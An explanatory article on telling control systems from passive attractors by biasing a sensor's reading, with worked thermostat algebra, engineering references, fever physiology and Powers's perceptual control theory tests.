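# Telling control from passive convergence by falsifying a system's sensor

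## What is the difference between a controller and a passive attractor?

A controller is a system that senses a variable and acts on the reading to keep that variable near some value. A passive attractor is a state that a system returns to through physical forces or flows alone, with no sensor involved. A room with a working thermostat contains a controller, and a ball in a bowl has a passive attractor at the bottom. If someone opens a window or pushes the ball up the side, the room's temperature and the ball both return to where they were. An observer who sees only the recovery cannot tell which kind of system produced it. One way to find out is to falsify the reading a controller would have to act on and see whether the system settles somewhere else.

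The problem turns up in largely unrelated fields. Physiologists argue about whether the body defends a particular weight or just drifts to one. Neuroscientists have argued about whether an arm finds its target by sensing where it is or because muscles behave like springs. Philosophers have argued about how things with goals differ from things that only appear to have them. People who train software agents face a version of the problem too, with the advantage that they can change what an agent observes without changing the world it acts in.

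### Different starts, same end

In Rutgers' *Equilibrium*, a classroom demonstration, the teacher sets a ball in the hollow of a curved mirror, and it always rolls back to the middle. On the mirror's domed back, a small nudge makes the ball roll away and not return. On a flat table, the ball stays wherever the nudge leaves it. Physicists call only the first case a stable equilibrium.

On a cold day, a house has its thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius. The rooms may start at 12 because the family has been away, or at 25 because guests have just left. In either case, a wall thermometer shows about 20 some hours later.

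Biologists use the word equifinality for reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. In the 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole, though undersized, larva instead of half of one. Driesch could not see how any mechanism would do that, and he turned to vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy did not adopt vitalism, but according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, he held that equifinality characterises organisms and not physical devices, a distinction that computer models of such behaviour have since blurred.

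A marble is a simple physical object, yet it ends up at the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim. A system can therefore reach the same place by different routes without having a purpose. People understandably see purpose in this behavior because the end seems to explain the route.

An open system can reach the same end state from different starting points without a sensor. Bertalanffy's followers might answer that equifinality belongs to open systems, those that exchange matter or energy with their surroundings, which is how Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* defines it. But a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, which the philosopher of science Naftali Weinberger uses as a running example in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), is an open system with no sensor. Deeper water raises the pressure at the drain and speeds the outflow, so the level rises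 or falls until water leaves as fast as it enters. The tub ends at the same depth whether it starts empty or nearly full.

### Once round the thermostat's loop

Tracing one correction around the whole loop shows what the house has and the bowl lacks. Suppose the room has dropped to 17 degrees.

The air temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that a controller keeps near a value despite disturbances. A sensor inside the thermostat responds to it. In an old wall unit the sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and in a newer one it is an electronic component whose resistance changes. Inside the device, the sensor's state represents the air temperature but is a separate physical quantity. William T. Powers's *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory* calls this state the perceptual signal. (Perceptual control theory, which Powers began to develop in the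 1950s, treats human and animal behaviour as control.) When the air is at 17 degrees, the signal has the value that corresponds to 17.

The thermostat also holds a reference value, or set point, which is the value of the perceptual signal at which the controller stops correcting. In an Oxford University Press textbook's example of a home thermostat set to 20 degrees, this value stays constant while the room warms and cools. A comparator takes the difference between the reference value and the perceptual signal. Macmillan's *Physiological systems are regulated to maintain homeostasis* uses the usual name for this difference, the error signal. Here the room is three degrees too cold, and this error switches on the furnace, which is the loop's output. The furnace warms the air, the sensor warms with it, and the error shrinks until it is gone and the furnace stops.

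Powers explains the same loop using a driver who keeps a car in its lane in a gusty crosswind. The driver compares how the road looks through the windscreen with how it ought to look, and turns the wheel to reduce the difference. A driver in a closed car cannot sense the wind, but does not need to, because the wind's effect on the car shows up in the view. A thermostat likewise cannot detect an open window. Powers also says that the driver's view of the road does not include a "right position". The driver supplies that, just as the thermostat, not the air, supplies the figure of 20.

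### Round the bowl

The ball also returns to the bottom after a disturbance. If you push it partway up the left side and let go, gravity pulls it straight down and the bowl pushes on it at right angles to the surface. On a slope these forces don't cancel, and the net force points along the surface towards the bottom. The bowl gets steeper towards the rim, so this force is stronger the farther you push the ball. The ball rolls down, overshoots, and rolls back and forth, losing a little energy to friction on each pass, until it stops at the one place where the surface is level and the net force is zero.

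A ball in a bowl has much in common with a thermostat. The ball's position is the variable, and a corrective force grows with the distance from the resting place and always points towards it. But the bowl has no sensor, perceptual signal, reference value or comparator. No part of the ball or the bowl has a state that represents the ball's position and could be wrong about it. The position determines the slope, the slope determines the force, and the force moves the ball. There is also no dial for the resting place, which depends on the shape of the bowl. Moving it requires bending or tilting the bowl, whereas a thermostat can be turned from 20 to 22 without changing the house, the furnace or the weather.

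An experimenter can warm the thermostat's metal strip with a fingertip, which adds practically no heat to the room yet shuts off the furnace. The slope under the ball might also be considered an intermediate link, but an experimenter can't change it separately in this way, because changing the slope changes the force on the ball, which amounts to pushing it.

Opening a system up and looking for the parts works with a wall thermostat, but less well with the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of early steam engines and which Weinberger analyses at length. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the steam valve a little; when it slows, they drop and open the valve. The same arms sense the speed and work the valve, and no separate component holds the desired speed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder has even denied that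 the governor represents the engine's speed at all. If there is room for that argument about so simple a machine, finding the comparator inside a living animal will be hard, and an experiment from outside looks more attractive.

### Why pushing does not settle it

Pushing a system and watching it recover doesn't show whether it is a controller or a passive attractor, because both recover. In control theory, such a push is called a disturbance, an outside influence on the physical variable itself, such as a draught that cools the air or a finger that moves the ball.

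Philosophers who wanted a scientific account of goals once hoped that two signs would be enough to identify a goal-directed system. Bedau sets them out in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system is plastic if it can reach its end state from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it adjusts when something deflects it. Bedau's example of a goal-directed system is the one that keeps the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys remove water faster or more slowly and its muscles release more or less of it. But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, and shows that requiring more than one mechanism does not solve it. If a pendulum with a steel bob hangs above a magnet, gravity and magnetism independently return it to its resting place, as kidneys and muscles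 both restore the blood's water level, but we would not say that the magnet gives the pendulum a goal. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, also grant that a ball in a bowl looks goal-directed, and contrast it with a homing torpedo, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel counted as truly goal-directed.

The engineering concept of negative feedback, in which a deviation sets off changes that reduce it, also fails to distinguish the thermostat from the ball. Weinberger argues that a pendulum and a bathtub have stabilising negative feedback too, so its presence cannot separate a governor from simpler things that settle down.

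A brief nudge is a crude test, though, and a lasting push looks more promising. If you blow steadily on the ball, it comes to rest a little way up the side, but cruise control holds a car at the chosen speed up a long hill. Perhaps controllers recover fully from a lasting push and passive systems only partly.

The governor breaks this rule. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, but the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. As Weinberger points out, the engine therefore settles at a slightly different speed for each load. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the present error. Cruise control also adds up past errors, so it keeps correcting until no error remains.

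The bathtub is an exception to the rule in the opposite direction. If the drain is permanently widened, water flows out faster at first. As the level drops, so does the pressure at the drain, and the outflow falls until it equals the inflow again. The water is now shallower, but an observer measuring only the outflow would record full recovery from a permanent disturbance.

How stiffly a system resists disturbances also doesn't show whether it is a controller, since a steep bowl resists more than a shallow one and a strong furnace more than a weak one. Powers treats opposition to disturbances as strong evidence of control, and against the theories he had in mind it is. He argues that if behaviour were a fixed series of movements, replaying the muscle tensions from yesterday's drive home would put the car in someone's front yard. This rules out a replayed plan but not a passive attractor like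 the bowl, which varies its response with each push without any plan or sensor.

### Falsifying the reading

An experimenter can test for control by introducing a sensor bias, a false offset in the sensor's report, without changing the physical variable itself. The experimenter then watches the settling value, the value at which the physical variable comes to rest. Suppose something warm taped to the thermostat makes it read two degrees too high. When the air is at 20, the perceptual signal corresponds to 22, so the furnace stays off. The room cools until the signal falls to 20, which happens when the air is at about 18, and it stays there for as long as the bias lasts. The ball in the bowl has no sensor to falsify, so it settles in the same place even if someone paints a false centre on the bowl or lays a misprinted ruler across the top. If the settling value moves in the opposite direction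 to the false offset, the system was acting on the reading. If it does not move, either the recovery came from something else or the experimenter falsified the wrong sensor.

The reasoning rests on the principle that control systems control what they sense, which Powers (1978) puts at the centre of the subject in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. One of his illustrations is a helmsman who steers by compass and remembers that magnetic north lies some degrees west of true north. He keeps the compass reading the same number of degrees east of the intended course, and the ship goes where it should. If he forgot the deviation, he would hold the reading on the intended course just as skilfully, and the ship would travel steadily to the west of it with no error showing on the compass.

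Powers observes that an artificial controller is useful only if its input depends strictly on the thing its user cares about. Its designers therefore have to protect the input from every other influence, for example by not mounting a thermostat above a radiator, whereas the test deliberately removes that protection.

It also requires a second instrument. Winter sun that warms the air by two degrees and a lamp that warms only the thermostat will both shut off the furnace, and the thermostat's display will end up at 20 in both cases. But the shutdown brings the room back to 20 in the first case and takes it away from 20 in the second. Only a separate thermometer, out of reach of the lamp, shows the difference. An ordinary thermostat switches its furnace fully on or off, so the temperature cycles within a narrow band, and the figure to compare is the middle of that band. How far the room moves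 depends on how strongly the loop corrects its errors. A strong loop moves the room nearly the full two degrees, a weaker one moves it less, and a loop that hardly corrects at all will look much like the bowl.

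## How does a false sensor reading tell the two apart?

A few lines of algebra show how far a false reading should move a controller, and why no way of pushing the system can replace one.

### A heated room in one equation

Let x be the temperature of a heated room. It changes over time according to

T dx/dt = −(x − x₀) + d + G(r − p), where p = x + b.

On the left, dx/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes, and T is a time constant. A larger T means the room responds more slowly. On the right, −(x − x₀) stands for heat leaking through the walls, where x₀ is the outdoor temperature, towards which an unheated room drifts. The disturbance d is any outside source of heat or cold, measured by how many degrees it alone would shift an unheated room. A stove that would keep the room 3 degrees warmer than the outdoors gives d = 3.

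The last term, G(r − p), is the heating, where p is the perceptual signal, r is the reference value and G is the loop gain. The loop gain is how strongly the loop corrects an error once the error's effect has gone all the way around the loop. If G is 9, each degree of error produces enough heat to hold the room 9 degrees above the outdoor temperature. The sensor bias b is zero when the sensor is accurate. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one adjusts the heat gradually, and it cools the room when the reading is above the reference value.

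The room settles when its temperature stops changing. Setting dx/dt to zero and putting x + b in place of p gives

0 = −x + x₀ + d + Gr − Gx − Gb.

Collecting the terms in x and dividing by 1 + G gives the settling value:

x* = (x₀ + d + G(r − b)) / (1 + G).

With no disturbance and no bias, the settling value is a weighted average of the outdoor temperature and the reference value, and a larger G puts more weight on the reference value. Each degree of disturbance moves the settling value by 1/(1 + G) of a degree. Each degree of sensor bias moves it by G/(1 + G) of a degree in the opposite direction. This second fraction is the bias response. The two fractions add up to one, so if a disturbance barely moves the settling value, a sensor bias moves it by almost the full size of the bias.

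Suppose it is 10 degrees outdoors, the reference value is 20 and G is 9. The room settles at (10 + 180)/10 = 19, a degree short of the reference value because the heater only runs when there is some error. A stove that would warm the room by 3 degrees without the heater raises it only to 19.3. If the stove is removed and the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the room settles at (10 + 9 × 17)/10 = 16.3. That is 2.7 degrees below 19, a bias response of 2.7/3 = 0.9.

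When the bias comes on, the room is still at 19, so the reading jumps to 22. The heater then cools the room, and the reading falls with the temperature until the room is at 16.3 and the reading is at 19.3. A furnace that can only heat would switch off, and the room would cool through its walls to the same temperature, but more slowly.

A lecture from MIT (2012) distinguishes the error a control system perceives from the actual error. In this room, both are 1 degree before the sensor is biased. Afterwards, the actual error rises to 3.7 degrees, but the perceived error, the only one available inside the loop, falls to 0.7 degrees, so control appears to have improved.

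The reading also ended at 19.3 when the stove was on. It generally settles at (x₀ + Gr + d + b)/(1 + G), where d and b appear only as a sum. The stove and the faulty sensor therefore leave the same final reading, although heating should decrease for the stove and stay the same for the faulty sensor. Better design inside the loop cannot fully solve this. Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) show in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* that a standard loop with one input and one output cannot settle on its set point when both the sensor has a bias and the actuator, the part that acts on the system, has an offset. Stevens (2007) gives the general rule in *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society* that nobody can control a process better than they can measure it.

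### A passive room that behaves the same way

Now make the sensor accurate again, so that b is zero and p equals x. With the same numbers, the right-hand side of the equation is −(x − 10) + d + 9(20 − x). This simplifies to

T dx/dt = −10(x − 19) + d.

The reference value, the reading and the gain no longer appear in the equation. The same equation describes a passive attractor: a room of the same size with no heater, whose walls leak heat ten times as fast and whose surroundings are at 19 degrees. If both rooms start at the same temperature and contain identical stoves that are switched on and off on any shared schedule, their temperatures will follow exactly the same curve, because the equation has only one solution for a given starting point and disturbance. The rooms therefore recover at the same speed, and a lasting disturbance shifts their temperatures by the same amount. No experiment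 that only disturbs the temperature and measures it can show which room has the heater.

You can also tell the two apart in a building by checking the outdoor temperature or the fuel bill. With an animal or a cell, though, it is often unclear what corresponds to the outdoor temperature.

Robot engineers use this equivalence. Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985), postulated that no controller can give a machine an outward behaviour distinguishable from that of a purely physical system. Hogan wanted to treat a robot arm, its motors and its software as a single physical object, and pointed out that an arm that can hold a position must at least behave like a spring, exerting a force that depends on how far something has moved it. Hogan's claim about controllers is a postulate, not a theorem, and the physical systems it refers to may contain energy sources. For the heated room, the algebra above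 proves the equivalence.

The sensor bias is what separates the two rooms:

| What the experimenter does | Heated room settles at | Its reading settles at | Passive room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Adds a stove worth 3 degrees | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Makes the thermostat read 3 degrees too high | 16.3 | 19.3 | 19 |

In the passive room, the experimenter can still hang a thermostat on the wall and falsify its reading. Nothing in the room depends on that reading, so the temperature stays at 19.

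### How strong loops respond to a false reading

In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call the fraction of a disturbance that reaches the output the sensitivity. The fraction of sensor noise that reaches the output is the complementary sensitivity, because the two add up to one. Designers want both to be small but cannot make them so at the same frequency. Disturbances tend to change slowly and sensor noise quickly, so designers usually give the loop a high gain for slow signals and a low gain for fast ones.

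A control loop relies on its sensor most for slow signals, and a constant false offset is the slowest signal possible. An experimenter should therefore hold the false reading steady, since a well-designed controller may largely ignore one that flickers. The simple sum also applies only to settled values. Lanari points out in *Performance* that the sizes of the two sensitivities need not add up to one when a signal oscillates, because the two responses can be out of step.

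Raising the gain brings the bias response closer to one, but too high a gain can make the system unstable. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a process under proportional control, the kind the Watt governor uses. With gains of 1, 2 and 5, the output settles short of a new reference value by 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the step, which would correspond to bias responses of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83. The process oscillates more as the gain rises, and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

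Most industrial controllers avoid this problem with integral action, which adds up past errors, as cruise control does. Åström and Murray give a short proof that it removes the steady error. Suppose the controller's output and the error both settle at constant values. The output includes a running total of the error, so if the error were not zero, the total would keep changing and the output could not be constant. The settled error must therefore be zero. The proof holds for any process that settles, however irregular its physics.

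The error in this proof is the one the controller acts on, r − p. When it reaches zero, the reading x + b equals the reference value r, so the room settles at r − b and the bias response is exactly one. In the example, integral action would hold the room at 20 with or without the stove, and a sensor that read 3 degrees too high would lower it by the full 3 degrees, to 17. Integral action is very common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong in which about 98 per cent of the controllers used it.

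Full recovery from a lasting push still does not prove control, because a passive system can also behave like one with integral action. When a steady current is fed into a capacitor, a resistor and an ideal coil connected in parallel, the voltage rises at first, then returns to zero as the coil gradually takes over the whole current. The circuit's equation has the same form as the equation for the room under integral control.

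A controller can also have a bias response of one without adding anything up itself. Stevens explains control with a toilet cistern, where a float measures the water level and closes the valve as the water rises. The adding up happens in the tank, where the incoming water accumulates until the float is high enough to shut the valve. If someone glues a piece of cork under the float so that it rides 3 centimetres higher, the water will be 3 centimetres lower after the next flush.

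An operational amplifier, a chip that multiplies the difference between two voltages by about a million, is an extreme case. Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* describes how engineers wire its output back to one of its inputs, which makes the output match the other input almost exactly. The two still match even if a badly distorting transistor circuit sits inside the loop. But a small battery in the wire that brings the output back makes the output wrong by nearly the battery's whole voltage, because the loop corrects faults in the part that produces the output but not in the part that measures it.

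### A path through a separate signal

The result does not depend on the particular equation, and a causal description lets us state it more generally. Weinberger draws systems that settle as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, in which a variable can influence its own rate of change. Any system that settles needs a path from a variable to its own rate of change. The temperature of the heated room affects how fast that temperature changes, and the position of the ball in the bowl affects how fast that position changes. The sensor test detects a path from x to its own rate of change that runs through a signal an experimenter can alter separately from x.

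Causal modellers usually treat an intervention as fixing a variable's value and cutting it off from its normal causes. Weinberger points out that doing this permanently to a variable in the feedback loop prevents the system from reaching its equilibrium. A sensor bias leaves the loop intact because it only adds an offset to the reading, which still rises and falls with the room's temperature. The experimenter can then measure where the system settles.

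The running bathtub settles because the pressure at the drain rises with the depth. Pressure can be changed separately from depth, so it might seem to be a signal. Someone could seal the tub with a lid and pump in air until the pressure at the drain matched that of water 3 centimetres deeper. The tub would then settle 3 centimetres shallower, just as if it had a biased sensor.

In the tub, the compressed air itself drives out the extra water, so the experimenter is pushing on the water as directly as a finger pushes the ball. A fingertip on a thermostat, by contrast, does none of the cooling that follows. A signal is separately alterable if an experimenter can change it without supplying the heat, water or force that then moves the variable. This is partly a matter of degree, since even a fingertip warms the air a little, but that direct effect is usually far smaller than the system's response.

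The Earth fails this condition as clearly as the bathtub does. According to Do the Math, if the planet's absolute temperature departs from normal by 1 per cent, the rate at which it loses heat changes by about 4 per cent, in the direction that corrects the departure. But the radiation that responds to the temperature also cools the planet, so nobody can change it without changing the planet's heat balance.

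The Watt governor meets the condition, even though it has no separate sensor. Weinberger's equation for the spinning arms implies that the speed at any given angle is inversely proportional to the square root of the arms' length. The load determines how much steam the engine needs, and therefore the angle. If a mechanic fits arms that are 21 per cent longer and leaves the valve linkage alone, the engine will settle about 9 per cent slower under the same load. At any given speed the longer arms swing out further, as if the engine were running faster than it is, and so let in less steam. They hardly brake the engine directly. By this test the governor is a control system, like the thermostat, but the test doesn't settle whether the governor represents anything.

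### Raising the reference value or lowering the reading

The settling value depends on r and b only through the difference r − b, so raising the reference value by 3 degrees has the same effect as making the sensor read 3 degrees too low. In the example, either change takes the room from 19 to 21.7. In both cases the error is 1.3 degrees and the heater gives out the same heat. Austria-Forum's *Control Theory Tutorial*, a textbook by Steven Frank, gives the general form, in which the reference signal and the sensor noise reach the output through the same factor with opposite signs. Someone who measures only the temperature can tell that one of the two has changed, but not which.

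This ambiguity matters in the study of fever, which physiologists usually describe as a rise in the body's thermostatic set point. In *Effects of prostaglandin E2 on the electrical properties of thermally classified neurons*, Ranels and Griffin (2005) recorded from 42 neurons in slices of rat brain, from a region that fever depends on. They applied prostaglandin E2, a substance the brain produces during infection. The average rate of the ten warm-sensitive neurons, which fire faster as they get warmer, fell from about 15 impulses a second to 12. The other 32 neurons respond little to temperature, and the least responsive of them sped up from 5.75 impulses a second to 6.5.

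In the models that Ranels and Griffin draw on, these two kinds of neuron compete for influence over the cells that switch on the body's heating and cooling. The steady neurons act roughly like a reference value and the warm-sensitive ones like a sensor. Either change alone would raise the temperature at which the body settles. The fever could therefore be described as a raised set point or as a sensor that now reads too low, and both descriptions would be partly right.

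Anastassov, Filo and colleagues (2023), in *A cybergenetic framework for engineering intein-mediated integral feedback control systems*, built controllers inside mammalian cells. In the basic design, the cell makes a reference molecule at a constant rate μ and a sensor molecule at a rate θx, proportional to the amount x of the protein under control. The two molecules cancel each other one for one, so the difference between their amounts changes at the rate μ − θx. This is integral action, and it makes the protein settle at μ/θ whatever else is going on in the cell. The same ambiguity appears in this ratio, because doubling the reference rate has the same effect on the settling value as halving the sensing rate.

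Recording the sensor's reading distinguishes a changed reference value from a false sensor reading. In the heated room, the reading settles at 21.7 when the reference value rises to 23, and at 18.7 when the sensor reads 3 degrees too low. In a nerve the reading is a firing rate, so the experimenter first has to learn which rate corresponds to which temperature, then check whether the treatment has changed that relation while the temperature stays the same. Brain slices are suitable for this because a slice cannot warm its own surroundings, which opens the feedback loop.

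The ambiguity doesn't matter for deciding whether a system is a controller, since a passive attractor has neither a reference value nor a reading. It becomes a problem when an experimenter applies a drug, sees the settling value move and concludes that the drug acted on the sensor.

### Running the test

A full test takes five steps. The figures below are for the example room, with 10 degrees outdoors, a reference value of 20 and a gain of 9.

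1. Change the sensor's report and nothing else, hold the change steady, and measure the room with a separate thermometer. A reading 3 degrees too high should bring the room down to 16.3, and a reading 3 degrees too low should take it up to 21.7. Trying both directions and more than one size guards against mistaking a slow drift for a response.

2. Repeat the procedure with a matched sham, which has the same physical side effects without the false reading. If the falsifying device is a small lamp beside the thermostat, the sham is the same lamp across the room, giving off the same heat. An unlit lamp beside the thermostat checks whether the object itself makes a difference, for instance by blocking a draught.

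3. Disturb the variable directly, which is also the basis of the Test for the Controlled Variable in perceptual control theory. A stove worth 3 degrees should move the room by only 0.3. If the room gives way to the stove completely, nothing was correcting the temperature at the time, and the lack of any response to the false reading would mean little.

4. Take the sensor out of the loop and disturb the room again. The neatest way is to freeze the reading at 19, the value it already has. The heater then keeps giving out the same heat and the room stays where it is, but the stove now moves it by the full 3 degrees, to 22. With integral action the frozen value has to equal the reference value, or the running total of error will keep growing. Comparing the two responses to the stove gives an independent estimate of the bias response. The stove moved the room 0.3 degrees with the sensor working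 and 3 degrees without it, a ratio of 0.1, so the bias response should be 0.9. A clear mismatch suggests that the falsification affected the room by some other route. The match doesn't rule out a second sensor, which can shrink the response to either one.

5. Record the falsified reading throughout. It should jump from 19 to 22 and then come most of the way back, to 19.3, as the room cools. Suppose the lamp has broken the thermostat and the furnace has simply stopped. The room would then cool too, which might pass for a positive result, but it would go on cooling to 10 degrees, and the reading would fall past 19 to 13.

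## How does perceptual control theory test for control?

William T. Powers, the medical physicist who founded perceptual control theory, called his method for finding out what a person is controlling the Test for the Controlled Variable. He described it as the nearest approach he knew to mind reading. The test rests on the claim that organisms "control what they sense, not what they do" (Powers, 1979, *The Nature of Robots*).

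Powers illustrated the claim with a demonstration at a cybernetics meeting in 1987. A person uses a joystick to draw a figure with a dot on the left of a screen. When the stick travels around a circle, the dot travels around with it. When the stick strays inside or outside that circle, the dot also moves inward or outward, and the farther the stick strays, the faster the dot moves. One person drew two squares and a triangle. A second dot, which copied the stick directly, showed that the hand had followed nearly the same circle each time. The small departures from the circle, which looked like clumsiness, produced the straight sides and corners. An observer watching only the hand could not have identified any of the figures.

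### Finding a controlled variable by pushing on it

Powers wrote *The Nature of Robots* for BYTE, a magazine for computer hobbyists, and included a program that let readers run an experiment. The screen shows three cursors, one above another. Each drifts left and right because the computer keeps adding a slowly changing disturbance to its position. A handle shifts all three, but it moves the middle cursor the opposite way from the other two. The person picks one cursor and holds it still for about a minute.

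The position of the top cursor is the sum of its disturbance and the handle's position, so to keep that cursor at the centre, the person has to keep the handle equal and opposite to the disturbance. Powers found that the handle typically correlated at 0.995 with the disturbance on the chosen cursor and at only about 0.1 with the cursor itself, even though the person could see the cursor but not the disturbance. Anyone using ordinary statistics to look for the stimulus behind the hand movements would therefore have picked the disturbance and rejected the cursor.

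In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken writes this result as two approximations that hold when a loop corrects errors strongly. The perceptual signal stays about equal to the reference value, and the output stays about equal and opposite to the disturbance.

A controlled variable does not have to stay still. In an experiment that Marken published in 1982, pressing an arrow key moved two lines on a screen at different rates, and slow random disturbances also moved them. Each of two people chose one line and moved it about at will. Marken then correlated the position of each line with the disturbance. In all 20 one-minute trials, the correlation was lower for the chosen line. The average correlations for the chosen and unchosen lines were −0.05 and 0.36 for one person, and 0.09 and 0.34 for the other. In the closest trial, they were 0.25 and 0.28.

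### The steps of the Test

Powers explains the Test with an imaginary life-sized statue that refuses to fall over. His nine steps come down to these:

1. Choose something that can vary and that a system might be controlling, such as the statue's angle from the vertical.
2. Work out how far a given push would move it if nothing were controlling it.
3. Push in different directions and by different amounts, and measure what happens. If the statue tilts about as far as predicted, stop, because there is no sign of control.
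4. If it tilts much less, find out what is opposing the push. It may be an iron rod propping up the statue, in which case the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod. Or the base may tilt against every push, driven by motors.
5. Look for the sensor. If there is none, stop.
6. Block the sensor and push again. If the opposition continues, it was the wrong sensor. In Powers's story, covering a nearby photocell only turns on the floodlights. When the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the statue tips.

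The blocking step in the 1979 article is "block it, so the variable cannot be sensed". If the experimenter finds no sensor whose loss ends control, Powers concludes that "no control system is proven to exist", which leaves open that there is one. In the cursor experiment, covering the cursor with a strip of cardboard is enough for the blocking step, since nobody can hold a cursor still while it is covered.

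Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, says that in the third step the actual effect should be at least ten times smaller than the predicted one. He also insists that opposition alone does not prove control. The experimenter must also show that the organism has to sense the variable in order to oppose the push, and a blindfold is often enough to show this. Powers says he designed the Test to need no model or guess about what is inside the organism, so that anyone could repeat it. This works well for vision, because the eyes are visible. For blood pressure or body fat, an experimenter has to know or guess a good deal of anatomy before blocking the sensor.

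When a system passes, the experimenter also learns the level at which it keeps the variable. Powers showed in 1978 how to measure that level in a rat that presses a lever for food. Suppose the rat gets a pellet for every ten presses and settles at 20 presses a minute, which earns two pellets a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, a rat that controls its food supply should press half as often. At two free pellets a minute it should stop, and Powers cites research consistent with this. The free pellets show the rate of food the rat maintains, but not whether it senses that rate by taste, by fullness or in some other way.

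### Area or perimeter

Pushing can also distinguish between two descriptions of what someone is doing. Marken's website has a game in which a solid circle sits near a rectangle whose height keeps changing. The player moves a mouse to change the rectangle's width, trying to keep the two shapes the same size. "Size" could mean area or perimeter. If the circle's area is 100, its circumference is about 35.4. When the rectangle is 5 high, matching the areas requires a width of 20, while matching the perimeters requires a width of about 12.7.

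The program scores both possibilities with a stability factor,

S = 1 − V_obs / V_exp,

where V_obs is the variance that the quantity actually showed and V_exp is the variance expected if nobody had been controlling it. A well-controlled quantity scores close to 1, and an uncontrolled one close to 0.

Suppose the height takes the values 5, 10 and 20 equally often, and the player keeps the area at exactly 100 by making the width 20, 10 and 5. The area never varies, so its stability factor is 1. The perimeter is 50, 40 and 50, with a variance of about 22. If the player had left the width at 10, the perimeter would have been 30, 40 and 60, with a variance of about 156. The stability factor for the perimeter is therefore 0.86, although the player was not controlling the perimeter.

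With heights of 8, 10 and 12.5, the perimeter would score 0.98, because a rectangle of constant area hardly changes its perimeter while it stays close to a square. Large disturbances distinguish control of area from control of perimeter better than small ones. Marken advises trying different definitions until one gives the highest score. A plot of width against height also helps, since it is a curve for someone controlling area and a straight line for someone controlling perimeter. Neither method helps much if the player is bad at the game, and Marken finds the perimeter particularly hard to control.

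The stability factor helps to find out what somebody is controlling, assuming that they are controlling something. It does not show that there is a controller, because a passive attractor that resists pushes will also get a high score if the experimenter computes the expected variance without allowing for whatever holds it in place.

### Why a high loop gain does not exclude a spring

Marken opens his book with a contrast from the psychologist William James. Iron filings rush to a magnet much as Romeo rushes to Juliet, but a card placed in between stops the filings, while Romeo climbs the wall. Marken concludes that the test of purpose is whether something reaches its goal despite disturbances, not just whether it heads there. But passive systems can also pass this test. A stream flows round a boulder on its way downhill, and a stiff spring holds its position against a push.

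Powers deals with the statue's iron rod by including its stiffness in the prediction. The statue then moves as far as predicted, and the inquiry ends. This works when the experimenter can measure the rod's stiffness. In an animal, the experimenter may have no independent measure of the passive parts' stiffness, and, as the algebra of the two rooms showed, no pattern of pushes can distinguish a passive system from a controller that behaves the same way.

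Powers's rule that a proper control system has a high loop gain might seem to help. In 1992 Jeff Hunter objected to the rule on CSGnet, the mailing list of the Control Systems Group, an association of researchers interested in Powers's theory. By Hunter's account, Powers required a gain of at least 5 and preferably 10 to 100, which would exclude most of the control in living things. Hunter offered a program with a gain of at most 0.5 that kept its variable within 8 units of zero 93 per cent of the time.

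Powers (1992), in *Loose control systems*, answered that the rule came from measurement. Most of the systems he and his colleagues had tested had gains well over 30, some had gains as high as 200, and gains in visual tasks were in the thousands. (He writes these gains as negative numbers because the feedback opposes the error.) A system with a gain of 0.5 leaves two-thirds of any disturbance uncorrected, and Powers saw little point in using such a system.

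Powers was defending the precision of ordinary behaviour, and his figures support him on that, but a spring can produce similar figures. In his 1978 paper, Powers calculates loop gain by multiplying the change in output per unit of input by the change in input per unit of output. This assumes nothing about what is inside the system, so it also applies to a spring, whose input is its stretch and whose output is its force. Suppose a push of one newton moves a block on a soft spring 31 millimetres. If someone attaches a second spring, 30 times as stiff, the same push moves the block only 1 millimetre. The loop gain is 30 if the second spring counts as the system and everything else as its environment. The people in Powers's 1978 experiments typically had a minimum gain of about 30 too, and left about 3 per cent of a disturbance uncorrected. The stability factor for the block's position, with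 the soft spring alone as the baseline, is 0.999.

A spring also can't always be identified by its bouncing. Indiana University's *Mass-Spring System and the Pollit-Bizzi Experiment* describes a Slinky in honey, which creeps back to its resting position without overshooting.

Demanding a much higher gain would not help either. In *S-R & PCT*, Powers (1993) imagines a control system with a loop gain of 1,000,000. An observer would see the output cancel the disturbance and the controlled variable stay where it was, as nearly as anyone could measure. The same is true of a statue bolted to bedrock. Powers also compares a high gain inside an organism to quantities such as mass in Newton's account of gravitation, which explain what people observe but cannot be observed directly. He was not discussing whether a gravitating system controls anything.

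A power supply is not a reliable criterion for control, even though it distinguishes a furnace, which burns fuel, from a spring, which only returns the energy that the push put into it. A contributor to CSGnet's *Engineering PCT* points out that loop gain is the gain of a signal going round the loop and has nothing to do with power. A running bathtub also depends on a steady supply from outside, but nothing in it measures the depth.

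A textbook definition that Powers later quoted gives a firmer answer. *Defining control. Review of literature* (Powers and Leach, 1995) collects definitions of control for the mailing list. In it, Powers suggested that the phrase "negative feedback control" would be enough to identify what he meant. "Negative feedback" alone would not, since passive systems such as the bathtub have it too. But he also quoted an engineering textbook by Charles Phillips and Royce Harbor, who write that to control a physical variable we must measure it, and who call the measuring system a sensor. Their definition excludes the spring, however stiff, because it has no sensor.

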